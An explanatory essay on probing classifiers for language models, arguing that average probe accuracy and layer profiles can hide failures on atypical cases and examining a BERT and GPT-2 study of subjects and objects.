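# Why average probing accuracy can mislead about what language models represent, and why atypical cases matter

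## What a probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every word. Engineers do not decide in advance what those numbers stand for. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from the vectors, such as whether a noun is the subject of its clause or whether a statement is true. When the probe is accurate, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property.

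*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review that papers still cite for the standard set-up, traces the idea of probing to two studies from 2015 and its settled form to work over the next three years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, still lists probes among the most widely used tools for analysing representations.

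### From words to vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into items from a fixed vocabulary, mostly whole words, plus fragments of rarer words. It stores one vector for each vocabulary item, called the static embedding. Linguists distinguish a word type, such as the vocabulary entry *dog*, from a word token, which is one occurrence of *dog* in a text. The static embedding belongs to the type, so every token of *dog* starts with the same vector, whatever the sentence.

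The model then adds a vector for the word's position in the text, and the sum is layer 0. Each later layer updates the vector in two moves. Attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then transforms each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

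Two facts about this formula matter for probing. First, only attention brings in information from other words, so a word's vector at layer 0 contains only its type and position. Second, each layer adds to the previous vector, so the layer-0 vector remains a term in the sum at every later layer.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences across three models. The vectors grew less alike in higher layers, and on average a single fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of their variation. Even so, information about the word's identity remained. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that identified the input word from its vector very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, with a partial recovery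 after that.

Much of the evidence on probing comes from two older models, BERT and GPT-2, which differ in the context available to each word. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained the model to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so its attention covers the whole sentence at every layer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word, and its attention covers only the current word and those before it. The vector at a given position therefore depends only on the words up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains.

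*Love* is a noun in "Love is blind" and a verb in "Love your neighbour". GPT-2 gives it identical vectors in both, at every layer, because the model doesn't use later words and nothing precedes *Love* in either sentence. No probe could tell the noun from the verb using these vectors. BERT also uses the words that follow, so its vectors for the two can differ from layer 1 onwards.

### The experiment

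Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell the subjects of transitive verbs from their objects. Their procedure is typical:

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so the probe works only with vectors that the model already produces.
2. Run annotated sentences through it, keep each noun's vector at every layer, and attach the label "subject" or "object" from the annotation.
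3. Train a separate classifier for each layer, and one more on the static embeddings.
4. Score each classifier on examples held out from its training.
5. Plot the scores against the layers. The resulting curve is the layer profile.

The classifier itself can be very simple. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the word's vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe predicts "subject" when $p$ exceeds one half. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. A probe with one hidden layer puts an extra step in between:

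$$p = \sigma\big(v^\top \phi(Uh + c) + b\big).$$

Here the matrix $U$ and the constants $c$ turn the vector into a shorter list of intermediate numbers, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function (such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and $v$ weights the results. Papadimitriou and her co-authors used 64 intermediate numbers. The base version of BERT has 768 numbers per vector, so a linear probe on it has 769 adjustable parameters and one like theirs has about 49,000.

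Adding a hidden layer changes what a probe can compute as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a vector contains two separate features, one for whether a noun comes before its verb and one for whether the clause is active or passive. The noun names the doer of the action if it comes before the verb in an active clause ("the chef chopped the onion") or after it in a passive one ("the onion was chopped by the chef"). No linear probe can identify the doer from those two features alone, because the answer depends on how they combine. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them, so it can identify the doer even if the model never combined them itself.

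Researchers draw broad conclusions from layer profiles. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an early and influential case, the pipeline hypothesis. Its proponents compared probe accuracies for different linguistic tasks across BERT's layers and argued that BERT picks up surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, the same order as a classical language-processing system. Researchers also often sweep through the layers to find the activations that best suit a given probe, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes, and the middle layers often do well.

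### The usual inference

Written out, the reasoning from a probe to a claim about the model has three lines:

1. A probe trained on layer *k* predicts the property accurately.
2. The accuracy comes from the representation at layer *k*.
3. So layer *k* encodes the property.

Ethayarajh explains the idea behind probing: if a simple linear model can learn to predict a property accurately from representations, they must already have contained that information. In a stronger version of this idea, a language model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict it consistently.

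The word "accurately" in line 1 needs a point of comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 85% of the examples have the same label, a classifier that always gives that label scores 85 without using the vectors. Probes also do surprisingly well on models with randomised weights. And the score is an average over whatever examples the researcher happened to collect. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) argues that probing data should cover a model's corner cases, much as a software test suite does. A random sample of ordinary text would cover them only by chance.

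Belinkov writes a probe's score as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $g$ is the probe, $f$ the model, $\mathcal{D}_O$ the model's training data and $\mathcal{D}_P$ the probe's data. The score is supposed to support a conclusion about $f$, but a high score may be due more to $g$ or $\mathcal{D}_P$.

It owes too much to $g$ when the probe has learned the task itself. The hidden-layer probe that works out who did the chopping is one example. Memorising is another. If *onion* is an object every time it turns up in the training data, a probe can learn to answer "object" for any vector recognisable as an onion's. Held-out sentences offer little protection here, since they contain new tokens of mostly old types. (Control tasks, which give each word type a random label, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising alone.)

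Not everyone accepts that this is a failure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the representation encodes structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy. For them, probing should estimate the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$, meaning how much uncertainty about the label goes away once one has the vector. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, puts a floor under that quantity:

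$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe gives a higher lower bound on mutual information, and so a better estimate of it. This is a reason to always use the best probe available, however large, but only if mutual information is what researchers want to measure, and there is good reason to think it isn't.

A probe's score depends too much on $\mathcal{D}_P$ when the probe relies on a shortcut cue, a feature that usually goes with the label but doesn't define it. For example, nouns for people are subjects more often than nouns for vegetables are, so in ordinary text a probe can get most grammatical roles right from word meaning. The vector does contain the information the probe uses, but that information is about word meaning, not grammatical role. Using a smaller probe doesn't fix this, because even a linear probe can pick up word meaning.

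Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a small piece of arithmetic that shows how completely a score can hide this. Let $T$ be the target property and $N$ some other attribute, each either 0 or 1. Compare two scores that a probe might assign:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1).$$

Under $s_2$, every example with the target property scores at least 1, and every example without it scores at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one, which is a perfect result on the usual measure of ranking. Yet $s_2$ changes whenever $N$ changes, even if $T$ stays the same. This dependence on $N$ causes no errors here, but a real probe may depend on $N$ far more heavily, and it then makes errors wherever $N$ and $T$ differ. If such cases are rare in the test data, these errors barely lower the average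 accuracy.

Even if lines 1 and 2 both hold, line 3 can mislead, because the model may never use the information that the probe found. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and that training doesn't involve the model's own predictions. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

### Three senses of "encodes"

Much of the disagreement about line 3 comes from the word "encodes", which people use for at least three different things.

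The weakest sense is that the information is present in principle, meaning that someone with unlimited ingenuity could work out the property from the vectors. This is true of nearly every property. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that left-to-right transformers almost surely give different texts different vectors. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from the vectors of a single layer. The vectors therefore determine any property that the text determines. Pimentel and colleagues had already concluded that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, on the mild assumption that no two of its contextual vectors coincide.

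Measured by mutual information, BERT's layer 1 and layer 12 encode grammatical role equally well, so a layer profile should be flat. Researchers draw layer profiles to find out where in the network something happens, so they can't be trying to measure mutual information. Layer 0 is the exception because a single noun's vector there contains only the word and its position, which don't determine whether the noun is a subject. A probe that scores well on that layer can only be relying on the tendency of particular words or positions to go with particular roles.

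The second sense is that a given kind of probe can decode the property after training on a given amount of data. A probing experiment measures this, provided that the probe didn't rely on a shortcut. Decodability always depends on the probe. In the chopping example, a probe can decode the doer of the action only if it has a hidden layer. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, since a different probe might find it. Decodability also doesn't measure how prominent the property is. In one of the speech models that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines, a probe could read phonetic features from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy, although those features accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the vectors.

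Belinkov thinks that relative claims of this second kind, such as how extractable a property is, remain valid despite the criticisms of probing, while absolute claims about the quality of a representation seem hard to support. Some current papers make only claims of this kind. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* reports results for linear and nonlinear probes side by side, treats accuracy as a measure of decodability, and makes no claim about causes.

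In the third and strongest sense, the model uses the information, so changing it in the vector changes the model's output to match. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe often recovered the right answer on trials where the model gave a wrong one. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the claims that probing cannot support. They allow "P is encoded", but that seems too generous unless someone has ruled out shortcuts. They warn in their own survey that a probe may be detecting a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

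Some philosophers think that representing a property takes more than using information about it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. The activations must bear information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input. The paper rejects the third criterion, but it is still useful for judging what a probe shows. Suppose an early layer gives *onion* an object-like vector even in "The onion chopped the chef", where it is the subject. One could say that the layer misrepresents the onion's grammatical role, or that it correctly represents what onions usually are in sentences and doesn't represent grammatical role at all. The probe's accuracy on ordinary sentences about chefs and onions would be the same either way.

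## How a high average can hide failure on atypical cases

Ordinary text contains few sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", in which the words' meanings suggest the wrong roles. A probe can therefore fail on nearly all of them and still have high average accuracy.

### What makes a case atypical

A case is typical if a shortcut cue gives the right label for it, and atypical if the cue gives the wrong one. For example, if the cue is word meaning and the label is grammatical role, *onion* is a typical object in "The chef chopped the onion" and an atypical subject in "The onion made the chef cry".

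The same sentence can be atypical relative to one cue and typical relative to another. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) discuss the sentence "The map baffled the traveller". Travellers do things more often than maps do, so each noun on its own suggests the wrong role. But maps baffle travellers far more often than travellers baffle maps, so the sentence is typical relative to the two nouns and the verb together.

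An atypical case need not be rare. Reports about natural disasters probably contain many sentences with inanimate subjects and human objects, such as "The flood displaced the villagers." "The sommelier decanted the Gewürztraminer" is a rare sentence but a typical one, because word meaning is enough to identify the subject and object correctly.

An atypical sentence need not be hard to read. A child can understand "The onion made the chef cry", even though it is atypical for an onion to act on a chef. "The chef that the waiter the owner hired disliked chopped the onion" is very hard to read, but it describes a typical event, since the chef is the one likely to chop the onion.

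An out-of-distribution case is unlike the training data of the model or the probe. In "The blick daxed the wug", the made-up words have no meaning to serve as a cue, so the sentence is neither typical nor atypical. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that earlier probing studies controlled for word meaning by using made-up or randomly chosen words, which produces sentences that would hardly ever occur naturally. They preferred sentences in which word meaning is misleading.

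An adversarial case is an input that someone found by searching for failures of a particular model or probe. An attacker might try thousands of misspellings and stray commas in "The chef chopped the onion" and keep a version that makes the probe label the chef as an object. The word meanings would still indicate that the chef is the subject.

These categories overlap. "The onion chopped the chef" is atypical and rare, and probably out-of-distribution as well.

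### How often the words give the answer away

A predictor that uses only the cue is wrong on exactly the atypical cases, so its error rate equals the share of atypical cases in the data. Mahowald and colleagues measured something close to this error rate for grammatical role, using people as the predictors.

The researchers took transitive clauses from English text and reduced each one to its verb and two nouns, removing any endings that showed the nouns' roles. Participants saw the verb followed by the nouns in random order, such as *chewed*, *bone*, *dog*, and clicked on the one doing the action. Across four versions of the experiment, each with 500 to 589 clauses, 309 people chose correctly 88% to 90% of the time. They repeated the experiment in Russian, where word order is flexible and case endings mark the roles. With those endings removed, 79 Russian speakers chose correctly 86.7% of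 the time.

To cover more languages, they trained small neural networks on the same task, using fixed word vectors for the verb and the two nouns. Across 42 collections of annotated text in 30 languages, the median accuracy was 87%, ranging from 65% for a Chinese collection to 99% for a Hungarian one. The vectors represented words as they appeared in the text, so the networks could also use case endings in languages that have them. Accuracy averaged 89% in those languages and 82% in the others. The 82% figure is the better measure of how accurate the networks can be using word meaning alone.

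Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary in at most 10 to 15% of clauses. They say "at most" because their participants saw only three words, and the rest of the sentence or the text before it would often have made the meaning clear.

Accounting for guesses, however, raises the estimate. Someone who sees *meets*, *Petrarch*, *Laura* can't tell who met whom, but will still be right half the time. If every error in the English experiments came from a guess, 89% accuracy would mean that the words didn't settle the answer in 22% of clauses. The results for individual clauses fit this fairly well. In the first English experiment, accuracy was 80% or lower on about a fifth of the clauses, and only about 5% of clauses misled most of the people who saw them. So the share of atypical clauses depends on whether one counts only those whose words suggest the wrong answer or also those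 whose words give little indication of the answer.

The hardest clauses had an inanimate subject and an animate object, such as "shops have owners". They made up 48 of the 1,090 English clauses that the researchers sorted by animacy. The easiest clauses, which had an animate subject and an inanimate object, made up 436.

The experiments left out clauses with a pronoun as subject or object, which made up 85% of the transitive clauses in the original English sample. Many English pronouns show their role by their form (*he* and *him*, for instance). After checking 169 such clauses by hand, the researchers estimated that word order is redundant in about 95% of English transitive clauses when those with pronouns are included. This estimate applies only to word order, because a pronoun's form is itself a grammatical cue. But the effect for a probe is much the same, because *him* has its own static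 embedding, so a probe can tell without any context that it isn't a subject.

The estimates also cover only subjects and objects of transitive clauses. People would find it much harder to recover all the relations in a long sentence from a shuffled list of its words.

Mahowald and colleagues use their result to explain why several studies found that language models trained on text with scrambled word order do only a few percentage points worse than normal ones. If the words alone are enough about 90% of the time, we would expect a gap that small even from a model that fails whenever word order matters.

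The proportions can be similar in other tasks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In MNLI, a standard training set for this task, they counted 2,158 examples that this rule gets right and 261 that it gets wrong, so 11% of these examples are atypical. Even that share overstates how much a model could learn from the atypical examples, because in 133 of the 261 the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model could get those right with a second shortcut about negation.

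All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, scored well on MNLI's own test set. Their accuracy was mostly below 10% on new sentences where the word-overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would give 50%. The study tested the models' own answers rather than probes, but a probe trained on similarly skewed data can also reduce its training error by using the shortcut.

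### The arithmetic of the average

Suppose a test set has $N$ cases and a fraction $p$ of them are atypical. The probe gets $(1-p)N \cdot A_{\text{typ}}$ typical cases right and $pN \cdot A_{\text{atyp}}$ atypical ones, where $A_{\text{typ}}$ and $A_{\text{atyp}}$ are its accuracies on the two groups. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives the average accuracy:

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{typ}} + p\,A_{\text{atyp}}.$$

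Here is an invented example with $p = 0.12$:

| | Typical accuracy | Atypical accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Later layer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The average accuracy is $0.88 \times 0.97 + 0.12 \times 0.20 = 0.878$ for the early layer and $0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.12 \times 0.85 = 0.938$ for the later one. Atypical accuracy rises by 65 points between the two layers, but the average rises by only 6. The early layer gets four in five atypical cases wrong, much worse than a coin flip, because the probe relies on the cue. On a layer profile of average accuracy, this would look like a property that the model encodes well from the start and then refines a little.

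One can also run the formula backwards and ask what an average says about the atypical cases. The lowest atypical accuracy compatible with an average comes from assuming that the probe is perfect on typical cases:

$$A_{\text{atyp}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{p}.$$

If 12% of cases are atypical ($p = 0.12$), a probe with an average accuracy of 88% could get every atypical case wrong. An average of 94% guarantees only 50% accuracy on atypical cases. Guaranteeing 80% would take an average of at least 97.6%, and few probing results are that high. But a probe that averages 88% could also get every atypical case right and about 86% of the typical ones, so the average doesn't show that the probe fails on atypical cases.

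Other summary scores have the same weakness. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes to predict whether a model had solved a maths problem correctly. They compared the probes with the model's own judgement, measured by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked to assess its answer. Their summary score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. They proved that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught by reviewing the lowest-scoring answers, averaged over every possible number of reviews.

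An average such as AUROC can hide a difference that matters in practice. For Qwen2.5 7B on a set of grade-school problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.858 and the self-judgement's was 0.873, a gap too small to distinguish from noise. But a person with time to check only 5% of the answers would find 40% of the errors by using the probe to choose which ones to check, and 31% by using the self-judgement.

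### Why balanced labels don't solve this

Researchers often balance the labels in probing data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects, for example. This stops a probe from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. It does nothing about the link between the cue and the label, as another invented example shows:

| | Meaning suggests "subject" | Meaning suggests "object" |
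|---|---|---|
| 100 subjects | 88 | 12 |
| 100 objects | 12 | 88 |

The labels are perfectly balanced, and a probe that uses only word meaning still gets 176 of the 200 nouns right.

A better method is to balance the four cells of the table. With 50 nouns in each cell, a probe that used only word meaning would score 0.50. The early layer in the worked example would average 0.585 instead of 0.88, and the later layer would average 0.90. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy (2021)*, a paper on classifiers that rely on shortcuts, calls each combination of a label and an attribute a group and recommends judging a classifier by its accuracy on its worst group.

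The same paper found that balancing the labels alone was also surprisingly effective on its benchmarks. But many probing datasets already have balanced labels, so this method can't help with them. Balancing the groups requires knowing each example's group, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that these annotations are often unavailable or difficult to obtain.

Balancing a dataset for one cue can leave others in place. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) illustrates this with a toy dataset of texts labelled positive or negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but pairs of words still predict the label, so a classifier can memorise that "very good" is positive and then make mistakes on new sentences.

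A probe can also rely on a cue that isn't visible in the text. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. The model's own judgement of its answer usually matches the truth, so a probe could learn to detect that judgement instead. The atypical cases are wrong answers that the model rates as correct and right answers that it rates as wrong. In one example, a model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then puts the probability that this is correct at 0.86.

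Each question in this experiment contributed one correct and one incorrect answer, so the labels were perfectly balanced. Lu averaged the vectors of the correct answers, subtracted the average for the incorrect ones, and used the resulting direction as a simple probe. This procedure did not use the model's opinions. Lu then applied the direction from maths questions to questions about film actors, and vice versa, in four models. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model believed above right answers that the model rejected.

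### What splitting costs

The obvious remedy is to report the two accuracies separately. The trouble is that the atypical group is small, so its accuracy is uncertain. The standard error of an accuracy $\hat\theta$ measured on $n$ independent cases is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

If 12% of the 200 nouns in the test set are atypical, that is 24 nouns. If accuracy on those 24 is near 50%, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/24} \approx 0.10$, or 10 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The overall accuracy of 88% on all 200 nouns has a standard error of only 2.3 points.

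Twenty-four cases are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 85%, but not to tell at which layer most of the rise happens, because ten-point differences between neighbouring layers could easily be noise. Scoring every layer on the same nouns helps somewhat, since an unlucky selection affects all the layers. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 100 atypical nouns, which requires more than 800 nouns of ordinary text.

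Even these figures understate the uncertainty if the cases aren't independent. "The map baffled the traveller" contains two atypical nouns, and a probe that gets one wrong will often get the other wrong too. If the 24 nouns came from 12 sentences and the errors always came in pairs, the standard error would be 14 points.

The formula also becomes unreliable in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests and found that, with 100 questions per test, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For a probe that gets none of 24 cases right, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certain to be zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval.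 For 0 out of 24, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 14%. They also argue that researchers should treat each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, because the size of the whole benchmark doesn't make the estimate for any one part more certain.

Researchers can get more atypical cases by writing them, as McCoy and colleagues did when they generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of their templates. A large enough constructed set can make the estimate of $A_{\text{atyp}}$ as precise as needed, but it can't be used to estimate $p$. Lu makes this point about the conflict cases, which came from a filtered set of questions and so don't show how often a model's opinion differs from the truth in ordinary use.

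An average over a large group of atypical cases can also hide differences within the group. Among McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap cases, BERT got 0% right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, but 39% right when the sentences involved a conjunction. In one conjunction case, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't imply "The actor saw the doctor."

Researchers should choose their groups before they see the results, because if they keep dividing the data, they may find a group that scores low only by chance. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 88% on every kind of input. If researchers divide its test data into 20 arbitrary groups of 24 cases, there is about a 70% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower. That group would look like a weakness, and it would be easy to think of a reason for it.

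Choosing the groups based on the probe's own mistakes is even worse, because it guarantees low accuracy on the "atypical" cases. The cue used to define the groups has to come from another source, such as human guesses or static embeddings, which Papadimitriou and colleagues used to split their results for BERT's subjects and objects. Splits made after an experiment can still be useful. Mahowald and colleagues sorted their clauses by animacy only afterward, but linguists already knew that animate nouns tend to be agents, and the effect was very large.

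The same goes for other choices that affect the result. Lu averaged over a fixed range of layers, from 40% to 80% of the way through each model, to avoid picking whichever layer looked best. Gulati and Wunder chose one probe design for all their models and datasets before the evaluation.

### Averages that held up

Sometimes breaking results down by case shows that the average was a fair summary. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word from the word's vector. Average accuracy across letters was above 80% in most layers of every model. A few easy letters could have produced that average, so they plotted accuracy for each letter at each layer of one model, Qwen2.5-3B. For most letters, accuracy was high by the middle layers and stayed high.

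This rules out one way the average could have misled, but the probe could still be using a shortcut that works for every letter. For example, longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detected word length would do better than chance across the whole alphabet. Datta and colleagues made sure that no word appeared in both the training and the test data, which prevents memorising, but the probe could still use length. Comparing long words that contain a letter once with short words that contain it twice would test this more directly.

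Gulati and Wunder split their results on a set of competition-style maths problems by difficulty. Three models and five difficulty levels gave 15 groups, each with between 419 and 1,298 answers. The models' error rates ranged from 3.7% in the easiest group to 74.8% in the hardest, but the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.936. In all 15 groups, it was higher than the AUROC of the model's own judgement. The smallest lead was only 0.021, and the researchers gave no margins of error for individual levels. Still, the probes' overall advantage didn't come from easy problems alone.

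However, difficulty isn't a shortcut cue, so a probe that detects the model's opinion of its answer could do well at every difficulty level. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that they didn't test the conflict cases that Lu's work calls for. Simpler shortcuts also worked on the same problems. A classifier that used only seven surface features of the written solution, such as its length and number of digits, reached an AUROC of about 0.8.

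Average accuracy can also be high for every topic in a test set but much lower on new data. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes probes that detect different kinds of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was high for all the kinds plotted and varied little between them, with a mean of 0.90 on the test set. On out-of-distribution data, the mean fell to 0.65.

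A more demanding check is to write cases in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict what a user's request requires of a model along three dimensions. The researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading wording and tested the probes on the dimension each request was meant to disguise. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time. They beat a classifier that saw only which words the request contained by 12 to 23 points, depending on the dimension, so they were using more than those words. The probes got all three dimensions right for 60% of the requests.

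## Subjects and objects in BERT and GPT-2, split by how expected they are

In their 2022 study of grammatical role, Papadimitriou and colleagues profiled typical and atypical nouns separately across layers. They used the base version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, each with 12 layers. They chose English because its word order directly determines grammatical role and because they had enough parsed English text.

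### How they sorted the nouns

The nouns came from GUM and EWT, two collections of English text with annotated grammatical relations, according to *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*, a shorter version of the study by Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald. The probe design follows *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), in which Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues probed a multilingual version of BERT in 24 languages. Under that study's labelling rules, a noun is a transitive subject if its verb also has an object. The rules leave out pronouns, and they also leave out subjects of passive clauses, such as *lawyer* in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", because the lawyer isn't the one acting.

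With layers 0 to 12 and the static embeddings, the researchers trained 14 probes for each model.

The researchers also used the static-embedding probe to sort the nouns. If it gave a noun a probability above 0.5 of being a subject, they called that noun a prototypical subject, and otherwise a prototypical object. A noun is typical if its actual role matches its prototypical role, and atypical if it doesn't. In the table below, *man* is assumed to be a prototypical subject and *umbrella* a prototypical object.

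| | Static probe expects a subject | Static probe expects an object |
|---|---|---|
| Actual subject | Typical: *man* in "The man held the umbrella" | Atypical: *umbrella* in "The umbrella protected the man" |
| Actual object | Atypical: *man* in "The umbrella protected the man" | Typical: *umbrella* in "The man held the umbrella" |

The study's abstract describes the natural atypical sentences as ones with inanimate subjects or animate objects. Sorting by static embeddings probably picks out many of these, but the sorting rule doesn't use animacy.

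### The two layer profiles

For typical nouns, the probes were accurate at layer 0 and stayed accurate throughout the network. For atypical nouns, the early-layer predictions depended mostly on the word itself, so the probes tended to label *umbrella* an object even when it was the subject. The probability of the correct role rose gradually over the first half of the network, and the probes became accurate only after the middle layers.

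The GPT-2 results, given in an appendix, are similar but need a different interpretation because GPT-2 can't attend to later words. In "The umbrella protected the man", its vector for *umbrella* depends only on "The umbrella", so it can't contain information about who protected whom. It can reflect that no verb has appeared yet, which in English is usually enough to tell a subject from an object. A probe on GPT-2 can therefore classify an atypical subject correctly before the model has processed the words needed to determine what happens in the clause.

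Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that average probing accuracy may mislead, because it would be high at every layer. In the shorter version, they say the average would change only moderately across layers.

### How much would the average have hidden?

Neither version plots the average or reports what share of the test nouns were atypical, and the argument depends on that share. It could be well above the 12% in the earlier worked example. People in Mahowald and colleagues' experiments were wrong about 12% of the time when they saw the verb and both nouns, whereas the static probe is given only one noun.

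Mahowald and colleagues' animacy counts suggest how much harder that is. Of their 1,090 English clauses, 606 had two animate nouns or two inanimate ones, and 48 had an inanimate subject and an animate object. A rule that calls every animate noun a subject and every inanimate noun an object would get one noun wrong in each of the 606 clauses and both wrong in each of the 48, for a total of 702 errors on 2,180 nouns, or 32%. Static embeddings contain much more than animacy, so the probe should beat this rule, but an error rate of 20% or 25% wouldn't be surprising.

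If 25% of the nouns are atypical, the static probe averages 75%. A later layer with the accuracies from the worked example (95% on typical nouns and 85% on atypical ones) averages 92.5%. That rise would be easy to notice, but splitting the results would still be useful because the average wouldn't show that the whole improvement came from the atypical nouns.

The study's main graph also plots the average probability of "subject" rather than accuracy, and similar averages can go with very different accuracies. If a probe gives every atypical subject a probability of 0.6, it gets all of them right. If it gives 0.95 to three in five of them and 0.05 to the rest, the average is almost the same, but accuracy is only 60%. A smooth curve could therefore come from individual nouns switching abruptly from wrong to right at different layers, rather than from information about grammatical role building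 up gradually in each noun's vector.

### What the sorting rule builds in

The most obvious objection to the experiment is that it's circular. Atypical nouns are defined as those the static probe gets wrong, so the static probe's accuracy is 0% on atypical nouns and 100% on typical ones, whatever BERT is like. Even a static probe that guessed at random would produce this gap, because the nouns it guessed right would count as typical and the rest as atypical.

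Low accuracy at layer 0 is also almost guaranteed. By then the model has added only the word's position in the text, which helps a little because English subjects tend to come early. We therefore learn very little about BERT from the early gap between the two curves, and more from where the atypical curve rises and how high it gets.

Some of that rise could come from noise in the sorting. Imagine a second probe that also has only word information and is exactly as accurate as the first, but starts from different random weights. The two will disagree about some borderline nouns. Let $A$ be the accuracy of each probe and $d$ the share of test nouns on which they disagree. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one probe is right whenever they disagree. Because the probes are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements. The second probe's accuracy on the nouns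 that the first got wrong is therefore

$$A_{\text{atyp}} = \frac{d/2}{1-A}.$$

With $A = 0.88$, the second probe gets 8% of the atypical nouns right if the two probes disagree on 2% of all nouns, 25% if they disagree on 6%, and 50% if they disagree on 12%. It does this without any grammatical information. This is regression to the mean. If we choose cases because one noisy measurement went badly, the next measurement will usually look better.

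Noise is unlikely to explain the whole recovery. For noise alone to bring accuracy on atypical nouns to 85%, the two probes would have to disagree on about 20% of all nouns, which seems far too many for probes trained on the same embeddings. The second probe would also get as many typical nouns wrong as atypical nouns right, so typical accuracy would fall from 100% to about 88%. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe typical accuracy as steady, although a drop that size might not stand out on a graph.

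Still, a rise to about 50% is weak evidence of grammatical information. Probes trained and tested on sentences with locally scrambled word order also came close to chance on atypical nouns, so only the part of the curve above 50% needs explaining.

One check that takes little compute would be to train the sorting probe several times and keep only the nouns on which all the versions agree. Another word-only probe would then get almost none of the atypical nouns right, so any substantial rise in accuracy would have to come from something other than the word itself. This would also remove many nouns close to the cutoff. The published rule treats a subject with a probability of 0.49 as atypical, just like one with a probability of 0.02, although the word is hardly misleading at 0.49.

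Low accuracy in the early layers is also limited evidence about what those layers represent. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary text, where most nouns are typical, so the probes could fit their training data mostly from word meaning.

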